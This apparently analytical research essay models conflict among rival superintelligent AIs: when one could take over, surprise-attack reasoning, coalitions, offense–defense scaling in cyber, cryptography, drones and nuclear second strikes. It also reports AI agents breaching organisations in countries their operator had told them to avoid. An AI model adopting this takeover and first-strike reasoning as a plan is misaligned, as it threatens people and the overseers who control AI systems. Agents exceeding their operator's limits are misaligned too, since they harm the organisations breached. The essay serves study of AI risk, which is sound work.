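A stripped-down version of the model makes both conditions easier to see. Let f₁ and f₂ be the fractions of their resources that two rivals devote to fighting. If p₁ and p₂ are their shares of all resources, their fighting efforts are in the ratio f₁p₁ to f₂p₂, so

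p₁/p₂ = (f₁p₁ / f₂p₂)^m

The shares are on both sides of the equation because resources pay for fighting and fighting wins resources. Solving for them gives the point at which the contest settles:

p₁/p₂ = (f₁/f₂)^(m/(1 − m))

Suppose one AI devotes 20% of its resources to fighting and the other devotes 10%. If *m* is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the first AI ends up with twice as much as the second. If *m* is 0.75, the exponent is 3 and it ends up with 8 times as much. If *m* is 0.9, the exponent is 9 and it ends up with 512 times as much. At *m* = 1 the split never settles and the first AI eventually takes everything, so "low enough" in this version means below 1.

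The survival minimum can end the balance well before *m* reaches 1. When fighting pays better, every rival does more of it, and less is left to live on. Suppose that several identical rivals share 100 units of resources, and that each chooses the *f* that leaves it the most for production in the long run, given what the others choose. With *N* rivals, each will devote this fraction of its resources to fighting:

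f = m(N − 1) / (N − m)

| Decisiveness | Fraction spent on fighting, two rivals | Left for each of the two | Most rivals that can survive if each needs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9 | 1 |

At 0.9, neither of two perfectly matched rivals can cover its needs, because each has half the world and uses most of it to hold off the other.

To stay safe, an AI needs enough resources to keep running and to notice attacks and repair its defenses. It is hard to say how much that takes, but the amount probably rises as its rivals improve. An AI could in one sense survive on far less than a state can, because storing its weights on a disk takes almost nothing, but it cannot defend itself while it is not running.

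When the conditions fail, Hirshleifer expects anarchy to give way either to a more organized system, such as a hierarchy, or to what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds on to resources. Fish in the open sea live in amorphy because their food moves too much to be worth guarding. Data centers and power plants don't move, so a hierarchy with one AI on top seems more likely for AIs.

Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, agrees that a violent anarchy is fragile but objects that Hirshleifer overlooks peaceful ones. Parties lose a lot by fighting, so they have good reason to develop rules and settle disputes by arbitration, even with no authority above them. Dowd's main example is the Law Merchant of medieval Europe, under which traders ran their own courts. When a fish seller called John of Homing sold a batch of herring that turned out to contain sticklebacks and rotten fish,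 he compensated the buyer because other merchants would otherwise have stopped dealing with him.

That threat worked because John needed the other merchants more than they needed him. An AI would have less to fear from a boycott if it could produce everything it wanted by itself, and nothing to fear if it could defeat all the others. Peaceful anarchy among AIs therefore seems to require either real gains from trade or a group strong enough to punish any member.

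### Why patient rivals may fight

Rivals that could coexist may still prefer to end the contest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a war can change the two sides' positions far into the future, while under peace both sides must stay armed and divide their output again every year. A party that cares enough about the future may therefore choose war over a peace that is better in the short run, even if it has full information and judges its rival correctly.

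In a simple example, two equal AIs share an output of 100 a year, and each spends 20 of its 50 on arms and keeps 30. A war would destroy half of one year's output, and the winner would own everything from then on, with no need for arms. In the year of the war, each AI still spends 20 on arms and has an even chance of winning the remaining 50, so its expected gain is 25 − 20 = 5. In every later year, its even chance of owning the full 100 is worth 50 on average. War therefore leaves each AI 25 worse off than under peace in the first year and, on average, 20 better off in each later year. Counting the year of the war, an AI that looked one or two years ahead would keep the peace, but it would fight if it looked three years ahead.

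This argument seems more worrying for AIs than for governments, because an AI could plan for millions of years, while a politician may lose office in a few. The example assumes that the AI will accept even odds of being destroyed and that the war leaves a clear winner. An AI would have much less reason to start a war if it were cautious or expected the loser to ruin what the winner would gain.

### What a defender's advantage changes

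In everyday language, a contest with low decisiveness and a contest that favors defenders sound alike, because both protect the weaker side. In the formula they are different things. Decisiveness sets how much extra effort matters, whoever makes it. A defender's advantage raises one side's chances even when both make the same effort. Garfinkel and Skaperdas represent it with a weight φ between 0 and 1. If party 1 is the defender, the formula becomes

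p₁/p₂ = (φ / (1 − φ)) × (F₁/F₂)^m

If both sides make equal efforts, the defender's chance of winning is φ. If φ is 0.75, the multiplier is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the defender wins three times out of four.

The same multiplier helps the defender much less in a more decisive contest, where *m* is higher. With the multiplier at 3 and *m* at 1, an attacker needs three times the defender's effort for an even chance, which matches the old rule of thumb for ground war. With *m* at 0.5 it needs nine times the effort, and with *m* at 2 it needs only 1.73 times.

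A defender's advantage can still preserve a balance in a decisive contest, but only while the rivals are fairly close in strength. With the multiplier still at 3 and *m* at 2, a leader that is 1.5 times as strong as its rival has a 43% chance of winning if it attacks, and may well decide not to. A leader that is twice as strong has a 57% chance. An attacker is more likely to win than lose only if it is more than 1.73 times as strong as its rival. Past that point, each partial victory makes the next one easier. An AI could reach that lead without fighting, by growing faster than its rival for long enough.

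The multiplier may not stay fixed either, since the balance between attack and defense may shift as both AIs invest more in each.

### Would an AI made of many copies act as one?

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Hirshleifer by modeling the rivals as groups with a collective action problem, in which each member would like the others to do the fighting. In Hirshleifer's model each rival makes decisions as a unit, and by Hausken's account the mix of fighting and production abruptly breaks down at some level of decisiveness above 1. In Hausken's model, fighting and production can continue side by side even when decisiveness is above 1 and each member needs a high income.

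In a group of ten that divides its winnings equally, a member that spends 1 unit on fighting and wins 5 units for the group gets back only 0.5, so it has no reason to fight. A single ruler commanding all ten would spend that unit. Groups with this problem fight less than they could, which makes a leading group slower to press its advantage.

In Hausken's model, the balance gradually becomes easier to upset as decisiveness rises. It is also easier to upset when fighting is costly, when the groups differ in fighting skill, and, perhaps surprisingly, when they are equal in size. Higher decisiveness reduces the number of groups that can coexist, while costlier fighting increases it.

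Members of a group free ride only if they want something for themselves. A superintelligent AI might run as millions of copies. If every copy wants the same thing for the world, such as the largest possible number of paperclips, no copy gains by leaving the fighting to the others. The copies would then behave like Hirshleifer's single decision-maker, and his stricter condition would apply.

Copies might not stay that uniform. An AI's goal could refer to itself, so that each copy wanted power for itself. Copies that learn from different experiences could come to want different things, and a rival might corrupt some of them. Slow or insecure communication would also make a large AI clumsier, though that is a different problem from free riding. Beren Millidge, who doubts that a takeover would be quick, expects AIs to have much less of this trouble than human organizations do, partly because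 copies could exchange their internal states directly instead of talking. If he is right, an AI would continue to benefit from growing well beyond the size at which an empire would stop benefiting.

Making AIs better at coordinating internally could therefore make a world of several AIs less stable. Hausken's result applies better to an alliance of AIs with different goals than to the copies of one AI.

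### How self-interest could protect the weak

The discussion so far has treated each rival as fighting alone. With three or more, the weaker ones can join forces, and under some rules that is enough to keep all of them alive.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, model states that each want as much as possible of a single resource, which can be divided into any amounts and determines who can defeat whom. No outside party enforces agreements. They conclude that in at least one such world, competition and self-interest alone let every state keep its sovereignty.

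A small example with similar assumptions illustrates the argument. Suppose any side with more than half of all resources can defeat the rest with certainty and without losing any resources. A has 45 units, B has 35 and C has 20.

A and B together could seize everything C has. But if A came out of the war with more than 50, it could conquer B next. B will therefore join only if it gets at least 15 of C's 20 units, which leaves at most 5 for A. C can save itself by giving A those 5 units right away. A then has 50, B has 35 and C has 15, and A has gained as much as it could have from the war. All three survive, because A cannot defeat B and C together, since they also have 50, and B will not help A take more, since any further gain would put A above half.

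C survives because the others cannot ignore it. If four states instead have 40, 30, 25 and 5, any two of the three larger states have more than half between them, so adding the smallest never turns a losing side into a winning one. The others don't need it as an ally, and it has too little to trade for protection. Under these rules, every state is safe only if none has more than half and each can turn some losing side into a winning one. An AI with a small fraction of the world's computing power could be in the smallest state's position, even if the large AIs never fought each other.

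C survives, but with a smaller share of resources. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose use "resource stability" for the stricter condition in which shares change only because some economies grow faster than others. C's gift to A preserves every state's sovereignty but does not meet this condition.

The working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990), compares its abstract world to the frictionless planes of physics. The example above is idealized in the same way, because it works only if everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is. If A secretly had 47 units when the others thought it had 45, C's gift would bring it to 52, and A could conquer them both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's proposal to keep AIs ignorant of each other's capabilities could discourage a first attack, but it would make this kind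 of balancing much harder.

### Would the trailing AIs unite against a leader?

Millidge argues that the rivals would stay in balance. He compares them to players in a multiplayer strategy game, where a larger empire earns more, expands faster and should in theory win. Against human opponents it usually doesn't, because the others see the threat and unite against it. After some reshuffling, the players typically end up in two evenly matched blocs. Millidge expects that a leading AI could beat any one rival but not several together, and that the resulting standoff among a few AIs could last indefinitely.

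Millidge notes that the effect is stronger in games than it has been among historical states, which have only sometimes united in time. Players can talk instantly and care about little except winning, while old empires communicated slowly and wanted many other things. AIs would communicate like the players, but it is less clear that they would have similar goals. Millidge's argument assumes that they would mostly want relative power.

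Fast growth is a problem for the coalition only if the leader grows faster than its rivals. If a leader has a strength of 40 and two rivals have 30 each, the rivals together are 1.5 times as strong, and they remain so if all three grow at the same rate. But if the leader doubles in strength every three months and the others every four, the leader catches up with their combined strength in seven months. The coalition's advantage is therefore greatest on the first day. With *m* at 2 and no advantage for either side, it would have a 69% chance of winning an immediate war and a 60% chance after three and a half months. A coalition that forms to contain a leader may therefore decide to attack early, while its chance of winning is highest.

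The faster strength grows, the more trailing AIs must ally to outweigh the leader. If they are two months behind and strength doubles every month, each has a quarter of the leader's strength, so it would take five of them, compared with only two if strength doubles every year.

These sums assume that the allies' strengths add up, which is plausible for factories and drones but less so for insight. Three AIs that each fail to find a flaw in the leader's software may also fail when they work together. If the contest depends on which side has the best idea, a coalition of slightly weaker AIs might be barely stronger than its best member.

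A surprise attack is probably the greater danger. In the example with A, B and C, the threatened state has time to make an offer before anyone attacks. Suppose instead that the leader, with 40 units, strikes one of its two rivals without warning, captures half of that rival's 30 units and destroys the rest. The leader now has 55 and the remaining rival has 30, so no coalition can stop it any longer. To prevent this, the trailing AIs would have to ally before they had proof of the leader's intentions, and keep enough forces ready to help each other at once.

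A trailing AI might also prefer to join the leader. Suppose the leader offers one rival an equal split of the other's 30 units. The leader would end up with 55 and its partner with 45. If decisiveness is 2, a lead of that size grows to about 5 to 1 within three rounds of the simple repeated contest, so the partner would only postpone its own defeat. It should refuse, or insist on at least 20 of the 30 units. If decisiveness is 0.5, the same lead shrinks and the partner can safely accept. Low decisiveness helps protect the last two AIs from each other, which makes it safer for them to attack a third together, although their attack is also less likely to succeed.

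An AI with modest goals might accept a junior position that no power-seeking AI would. If a hundredth of the leader's winnings would satisfy it completely, joining the leader could be its best option, provided it could hold the leader to the bargain.

Even AIs that all want the leader contained may do too little about it. Each would prefer that the others do the fighting, as in Hausken's groups. Each also has to consider what follows a victory, when the allies would need to divide the defeated leader's resources and whichever ended up largest could be the next threat. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that forming groups tends to reduce the severity of conflict even when members quarrel over the winnings. But if managing those quarrels uses any resources, a single group that includes everyone is generally not the most efficient arrangement. Two or more rival blocs, each with its own internal disputes,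 may therefore be a more realistic lasting balance than one alliance of all the AIs.

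## Does growing AI capability favor attackers or defenders?

More capable AIs will be better at both attacking and defending, but the two may not improve equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders, a pattern they call OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive". Better AI acts much like a larger budget, since an AI that searches software for flaws ten times as fast does the work of ten times as many people. If the pattern holds between AIs, there may be a dangerous middle stage of capability, and two rivals that got through it could be fairly safe from each other.

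### Covering the whole front

Garfinkel and Dafoe's first model is a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the front, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points. Take a front with 10 sectors, each with room for at most 10,000 soldiers per side. Fighting from prepared positions gives the defender an edge, so the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it has to overcome. If the defender has *D* troops in total and the attacker fills *k* sectors to capacity, the number of attackers that break through is

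k × (10,000 − 2D/10)

or zero if the bracket is negative.

| Troops on each side | Defenders in each sector | Sectors attacked | Attackers that break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

Larger armies help the attacker at first, because it can fill more sectors while the defender is still spread thinly across all of them. But with 50,000 troops on each side, the attacker would need more than 10,000 in a sector to break through, which is more than the sector could hold.

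Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that something similar happened in 1940. France had built the Maginot Line fortifications along part of its eastern border but not along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. The German war plan exploited the gap. If France and Germany had both spent twice as much, France might have closed the gap.

OD-scaling should appear wherever four conditions hold: a defender that fully covers a point can hold it, enough investment lets the defender cover every point, the attacker can find gaps until then, and the attack must get through somewhere to succeed.

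Missiles probably don't meet these conditions. If an attacker fires *A* missiles at a ship, the ship fires *D* interceptors, each interceptor stops its target with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits with probability *Q*, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 1, 10 missiles against 10 interceptors produce five hits, while 1,000 against 1,000 produce 500. A ship could in principle surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way long before the wall was complete. Larger arsenals on both sides therefore keep helping the attacker. Whether growing AI capability does the same depends largely on whether an AI could ever close every way into its systems.

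### A system with a hundred flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. They assume that the number of flaws is fixed and that one side's discoveries do not affect the other's.

As a simplified case, suppose a system has 100 flaws and each side finds any given flaw with probability *x*. The attacker can use a flaw only if it has found it and the defender has missed it, which has probability *x*(1 − *x*). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is

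1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^100

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker can expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 25 | almost 1 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The defender ends up safer than it started only when both sides find nearly all the flaws. It is no safer when both find 99% than when both find 1%, and the attacker's chance of success doesn't fall to one in ten until both find 99.9%. An attacker that needs several flaws is less likely to succeed. Stuxnet used four zero-days, and an attacker that needed four here would have about a 2% chance when both sides find 99%, though it would still be almost certain to succeed when both find 50%.

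If the attacker finds a share *a* of the flaws and the defender finds a different share *d*, then *a*(1 − *d*) replaces *x*(1 − *x*). When the attacker finds 1% of the flaws, raising the defender's share from zero to 1% lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 0.634 to 0.630. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that hunting for flaws does defenders little good for this reason. But when the defender finds 99.9%, even an attacker that finds every flaw has only a 0.10 chance of success. An AI that had found nearly all the flaws could be fairly safe from a much better attacker.

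That conclusion depends on the two sides' discoveries being independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that overlap between them helps the defender, and they think automated tools may overlap more than human searchers do. But overlap does not always protect an AI that is behind. Suppose that flaws have a fixed order of difficulty and that each AI finds every flaw up to its own level. Two equal AIs would find the same flaws, so neither could attack the other. An AI slightly ahead would always know of some flaws that its rival had not found, until the rival had found every flaw that exists. When one AI leads by two months, this fixed order seems at least as plausible as independent discovery.

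### New flaws and slow repairs

Real software changes all the time. If every monthly update brought 100 new flaws and each side found 99.9% of them, the attacker would have about a 10% chance each month of finding a flaw the defender had missed, and about a 70% chance over a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect automated searching to favor defenders decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

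A flaw also stays dangerous until the defender has repaired it on every machine. A defender that finds 99.9% of the flaws but has installed only half of the repairs is about as exposed as one that finds half the flaws and repairs all of those. Human organizations are slow to make repairs. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, reports a median repair time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for other flaws. The data end in February 2026, so repair times may have changed since.

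Attackers have become much faster. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack that uses it fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023, according to figures from the security company Mandiant cited by Ezra and Zhang (2026) in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z. In 2025, attacks came an average of seven days before disclosure. Ezra and Zhang note that professional attackers were already exploiting flaws before they could be repaired when AI agents could not yet do this work, so AI did not create the gap. They think AI increases the number of people who can exploit it.

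Very little information may be enough to start an attack. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough description, before a fix was public. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. Finding more flaws can therefore hurt defenders for a while, if they publish fixes faster than users install them.

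OD-scaling assumes that defenders respond to a growing threat by investing more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that many organizations do not. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. These "trailing-edge organizations" rely on old software and small security teams, which until now was often a reasonable risk because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes each attack take less effort, so targets that were not worth a person's time become worth attacking.

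A campaign in August and September 2026 fits this argument. According to the security company GreyNoise, an attacker used AI agents running a Chinese DeepSeek model to break into at least 440 servers that ran PaperCut, a program for managing printers. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports GreyNoise's finding that the attacker went from an empty workspace to the first break-in in under four hours. At one point, the agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds. But they gained full administrator control over only 12 of the 395 organizations, or about 3%. They also broke into organizations in several countries that the attacker had told them to avoid.

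Unlike a school or office, a superintelligent AI could write a repair, test it and install it on all its machines without waiting for a budget or a meeting. It would still have to test, because a faulty repair could shut down its own data centers. It might also run on chips and firmware that it could not easily change. These figures are therefore good evidence of how exposed human institutions are, but weak evidence of how exposed an AI that maintains its own systems would be.

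### Finding flaws and using them

After finding a software flaw, an attacker has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to gain access. AI seems to have improved by different amounts at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected organizations to help them secure their software.

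Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing, into one score. On that score, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reports significant progress on simulated attacks with many steps. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the faster rate, although it is unclear whether this is a new trend or a single jump.

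The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But companies were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the same ones. Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

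One program in the review may already be close to the safe end of the curve. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners over its code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The surge elsewhere suggests that most software is nearer the middle, where both sides find many flaws and attackers benefit. Even a program like curl can still have flaws that every existing model misses and a smarter one would find.

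Attackers gain more directly than defenders from AI that writes better exploits, because they can use a working exploit to break in. Defenders can use one to prove that a suspected flaw is real, but they still have to make and install the repair.

Poireault reports an AISI estimate that open-weight models are now four to seven months behind the best models in cyber capability, down from a gap of six to ten months. Even if superintelligent rivals were only that far apart, the trailing one might miss flaws that the leader could exploit.

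### Which advantages would an AI defender have?

Several of the 18 asymmetries that Lohn collected could matter more between AIs than between people. For example, defenders decide which machines connect to each other, can slow down or block risky actions such as large file transfers, and can change a network's layout while an intruder is inside it. A superintelligent AI could presumably redesign its systems from scratch, with far fewer ways in. It could also examine more of the activity on its network than human staff, who have to discard much of the data.

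Defenders can also use more computing power than intruders. An attacker inside someone else's network has to run a small model on the victim's machines or send information out to a larger one, and either may give it away. A defender can search a gigabyte of its own software at leisure, while an intruder can't scan that much or send it out without risking discovery. So a superintelligent attacker may not be able to use its full intelligence inside the target's network. The defender's advantage would be smaller in an AI data center, which is full of the hardware an intruding AI would want, though the defender would probably notice a sudden loss of capacity.

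An attacker's advantages include needing only one success, choosing when to strike, and not having to keep a complex system running while it fights. Timing seems especially valuable between two AIs, because the leader can wait until it knows of a flaw that its rival is unlikely to find soon. The arguments that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and can share what they learn would be much weaker if each AI faced the other alone.

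An AI defender would also be a new kind of target. Lohn points out that deceptive inputs can make AI models detect things that are not there or miss real ones, and that more capable models have historically been harder to secure. If an attacker could trick the AI that controls a network's defenses, it could turn that AI's power to reconfigure the network against the network itself. An attacker might not need to break into a rival's computers if it could find an input that changed the rival's behavior.

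### Many attacks against many layers

AI also allows an attacker to try far more often. Until now, automated attacks on one target have tended to succeed or fail together, because they all use the same method. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks what happens if each attempt is different. Suppose an attack has to get past *n* separate defenses, and each one fails with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks gets past them all is

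L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Lohn considers layers of weak defenses that each fail 43% of the time. Ten layers keep the chance of a breach at about 0.1% against five attacks. Twenty keep it there against about 21,000 attacks, and 25 against about 1.5 million. Each extra layer more than doubles the number of attacks the defender can withstand at the same risk, so a modest number of extra layers offsets a huge increase in attacks.

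Attackers become much more dangerous by getting better than by attacking more often. If greater skill raised the failure rate of each defense from 43% to 60%, the chance that at least one of those 21,000 attacks would get through all 20 layers would rise from 0.1% to 54%. The formula also assumes that the layers fail independently. If all 20 run on the same operating system, a single flaw in it might let an attacker through all of them.

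Defenses can also work by delaying an intruder until the defender notices and removes it. If the defender detects intruders at rate λ and each layer takes time τ to beat, an attack gets through *n* layers undetected with probability e^(−λτn). If both sides become twice as fast, this probability stays the same because λτ does, but the attacker has time for more attempts. A change in relative speed matters far more. With 10 layers and λτ at 1, one attack in 22,000 succeeds, but if only the attacker becomes twice as fast, one in 148 does.

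Lohn also models attackers that learn how to beat each defense and only have to beat it once. If a system had 15 layers of defense, each layer took an average of 20 attempts to beat, and each attempt had a 5% chance of being detected, there would be less than a 5% chance that any of 100,000 such attackers would get through. Doubling the number of layers would reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

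The calculation assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, because criminals fear that defenders might listen in. Copies of one AI would have less reason to keep their findings from each other, and each could begin where the others had stopped. The model also leaves out a benefit to the defender, which can catch one copy, repair what it had broken, and so close that way in to every other copy. So although Lohn's result is encouraging about large numbers of attackers, it cannot be applied directly to one AI attacking with 100,000 copies of itself.

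### Could a defender prove that its software is safe?

A defender could prove that a program is free of whole classes of flaws, instead of looking for flaws one at a time. In formal verification, a programmer writes an exact description of what a program may and may not do, and then a mathematical proof that the code always obeys it. A computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author, even if the author is an AI that sometimes makes mistakes. Few programs have such proofs because writing them has traditionally taken experts far longer than writing the program itself, but AI reduces the work.

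In the example with 100 flaws, suppose that proofs rule out 90 of them and each side finds 99% of the other 10. The attacker's chance falls from 0.63 to about 0.09, roughly what it would be if the defender found 99.9% of the original 100 flaws instead of 99%. Lohn accepts that if defenders could make more of their systems provably secure, even a superhuman attacker would have fewer ways in. Murphy and Stone think that universal verification may be realistic for some well-equipped companies but doubt that it is for most. A superintelligent AI would presumably be more like the well-equipped companies.

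A proof that a program is secure depends on an accurate description of the program and its surroundings. If the description leaves out a harmful action, the proof does not rule that action out. An attacker can also bypass the proof by damaging a chip, reading secrets from its power use, or bribing someone who holds a key. Much of an advanced AI is also a neural network, whose weights do not come with an exact description of correct behavior. An AI might prove that nobody can alter its weights without permission and still be unable to prove that no message could mislead it.

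### When the mathematics itself is the weak point

Even perfect software usually relies on cryptography to keep messages secret and show who sent them. An AI spread over many sites would need it for its copies to coordinate without a rival reading or forging their messages. Most modern systems for exchanging keys depend on mathematical problems that experts believe are hard but nobody has proved to be. If someone found a fast way to solve one of these problems, repairing code would not protect the systems that depend on it.

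In November 2026 Anthropic published an attack of this general kind. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models found it. The attack concerns lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding certain points in such a grid is thought to be hard even for a quantum computer, so the US standards agency NIST chose lattice problems as the basis for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to withstand quantum attacks.

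The new method is a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that larger keys would therefore add less security against quantum computers than previously believed. At the key sizes in use, the new attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The security firm Trail of Bits reached the same conclusion. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, writes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. On December 3, NIST (2026) published a statement on the implications of recent research for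 cryptographic security.

CIRG expects the attack to improve in the near future, but it is unclear whether an improved version would make the standards easier to break. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining systems that rest on different mathematics, and designing software so that operators can replace any one of them quickly. Combining systems works like layered defense. If each of two systems had a 5% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%.

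A mathematical attack favors whoever finds it first more than a software flaw does, because one discovery could affect every machine that uses the same system, and a defender cannot know how many such discoveries remain. Anthropic shared its findings with several cryptographers two weeks before publication, but an AI preparing to attack a rival would keep its findings secret.

The research also helped defenders. The method exploits the extra structure that makes the NIST standards efficient, and Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. CIRG regards this, together with other results in the same release, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. An AI could also protect its most important messages from such attacks by giving its sites long random keys in advance and using each key only once. This old method, the one-time pad, keeps messages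 secret no matter how clever the attacker is, as long as nobody steals the keys. It is inconvenient for strangers on the internet, but much less so for copies of one AI that can plan ahead.

### Drones and disease

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) examined the use of drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found that they did not generally give attackers an advantage. Some people expect cheap drones to favor attackers automatically, since a large swarm can overwhelm a target that costs thousands of times as much as one drone. In these wars, however, air defenses and electronic jamming could defeat drones, which needed support from other forces to be effective. The side that was better at hiding its own forces and finding the enemy's did better, whether it was attacking or defending.

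Those wars did not involve the swarms of millions of drones that AI-run factories might build. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that larger swarms would help attackers at first. They consider it plausible but far from certain that defenders would catch up later. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely and destroy several attackers in turn, so they may be able to fill the air around it in a way that interceptor missiles cannot. An AI would care whether defenders catch up mainly because its data centers and power supply are physical targets.

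Biology may be worse for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found an advantage for offense there. A pathogen cannot infect a computer, so it can harm an AI only while that AI depends on people to run its power plants, make its chips or guard its buildings. Once the AI could replace those people with robots, a rival would gain little by making them ill. How well people could protect themselves is more a question about human survival than about rivalry between AIs.

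### From present systems to superintelligent ones

Today's contests mostly measure attackers against defenses that humans built and maintain. Only one of the tests in Epoch AI's combined score focuses explicitly on defense. In the simulated networks that AISI uses, designers chain flaws together for the AI to follow, so a way in always exists. Such a test can show that a model is good at finding a way in, but not whether a network designed by a superintelligent AI would have one.

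Attackers today also have different goals from a superintelligent AI with a single rival. A criminal who fails against one company moves on to an easier one, so well-defended organizations look safer than they would against an attacker with no other target, such as this AI. But the AI would also need to succeed against far more of its targets than a criminal does. Stealing passwords from 280 organizations, as the PaperCut agents did, is a success for a thief, but an AI that disabled 280 of its rival's 395 sites would then be at war with a rival that still had 115.

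OD-scaling predicts that defenders benefit once both sides can find nearly every flaw, but nobody has yet observed a conflict at that stage. Evidence from weaker systems could be misleading. If today's AIs are in the middle of the curve, each new model will make attacks look easier, and extending that trend would suggest that superintelligent attackers must win. The predicted reversal is not certain either, because it depends on the number of ways to attack being finite and on the defender being able to recognize all of them. A few months before Anthropic published its attack on lattice problems, a careful defender would have had no reason to include it among those ways.

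## Could an AI survive a surprise attack by hiding, hardening and spreading out?

An AI that cannot block every attack might still be safe if it could survive one and hit back. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this kind of safety during the Cold War, and Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider it a major reason they avoided total war. A superintelligent AI would need enough computers, electricity and weapons still working after an attack to hit back. No AI has tried this, so the evidence comes from nuclear forces, a recent wartime attack on data centers, and physical limits that apply to any attacker, however intelligent.

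### What a second strike requires

Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls second-strike capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. A state has this capability if some of its weapons would survive a first strike, someone could still get a launch order to them, and they could get past the attacker's defenses and do severe damage.

Nuclear powers protect their weapons in several ways. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes what an attacker would have to do about each:

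- Submarines hide in the ocean, so the attacker must track them in real time and destroy them all within minutes.
- Mobile launchers carry missiles that Russia and China can disperse when they expect trouble. They are easy to destroy once found, but very hard to keep track of for long enough.
- Silos have known positions, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit. They can also launch fastest, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt.

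An attacker with good missile defenses would not need to destroy all of its rival's weapons, because it could intercept the few that were left. Without those defenses, it would need to destroy the whole arsenal at once, which Lalwani called a "splendid first strike" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

Suppose a state has eight submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers. If an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each submarine, and the results are independent, it has only a 43% chance of sinking all eight. If it also has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, it has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100, and a 16% chance of destroying everything. One surviving submarine could still ruin many of the attacker's cities.

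Better sensing could change these odds. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, mentions that AI could combine data from huge numbers of sensors to track submarines, and could learn to recognize mobile missiles in satellite images. Army Technology reported that a 2018 paper from the research organization RAND, co-written by Lohn, suggested that advances in sensors might expose both kinds of weapon and make a first strike safer for the attacker. A new sensor that can find one submarine can probably also find others of the same design, so the results would be less independent, and the chance of sinking all eight could be much closer to 90% than to 43%.

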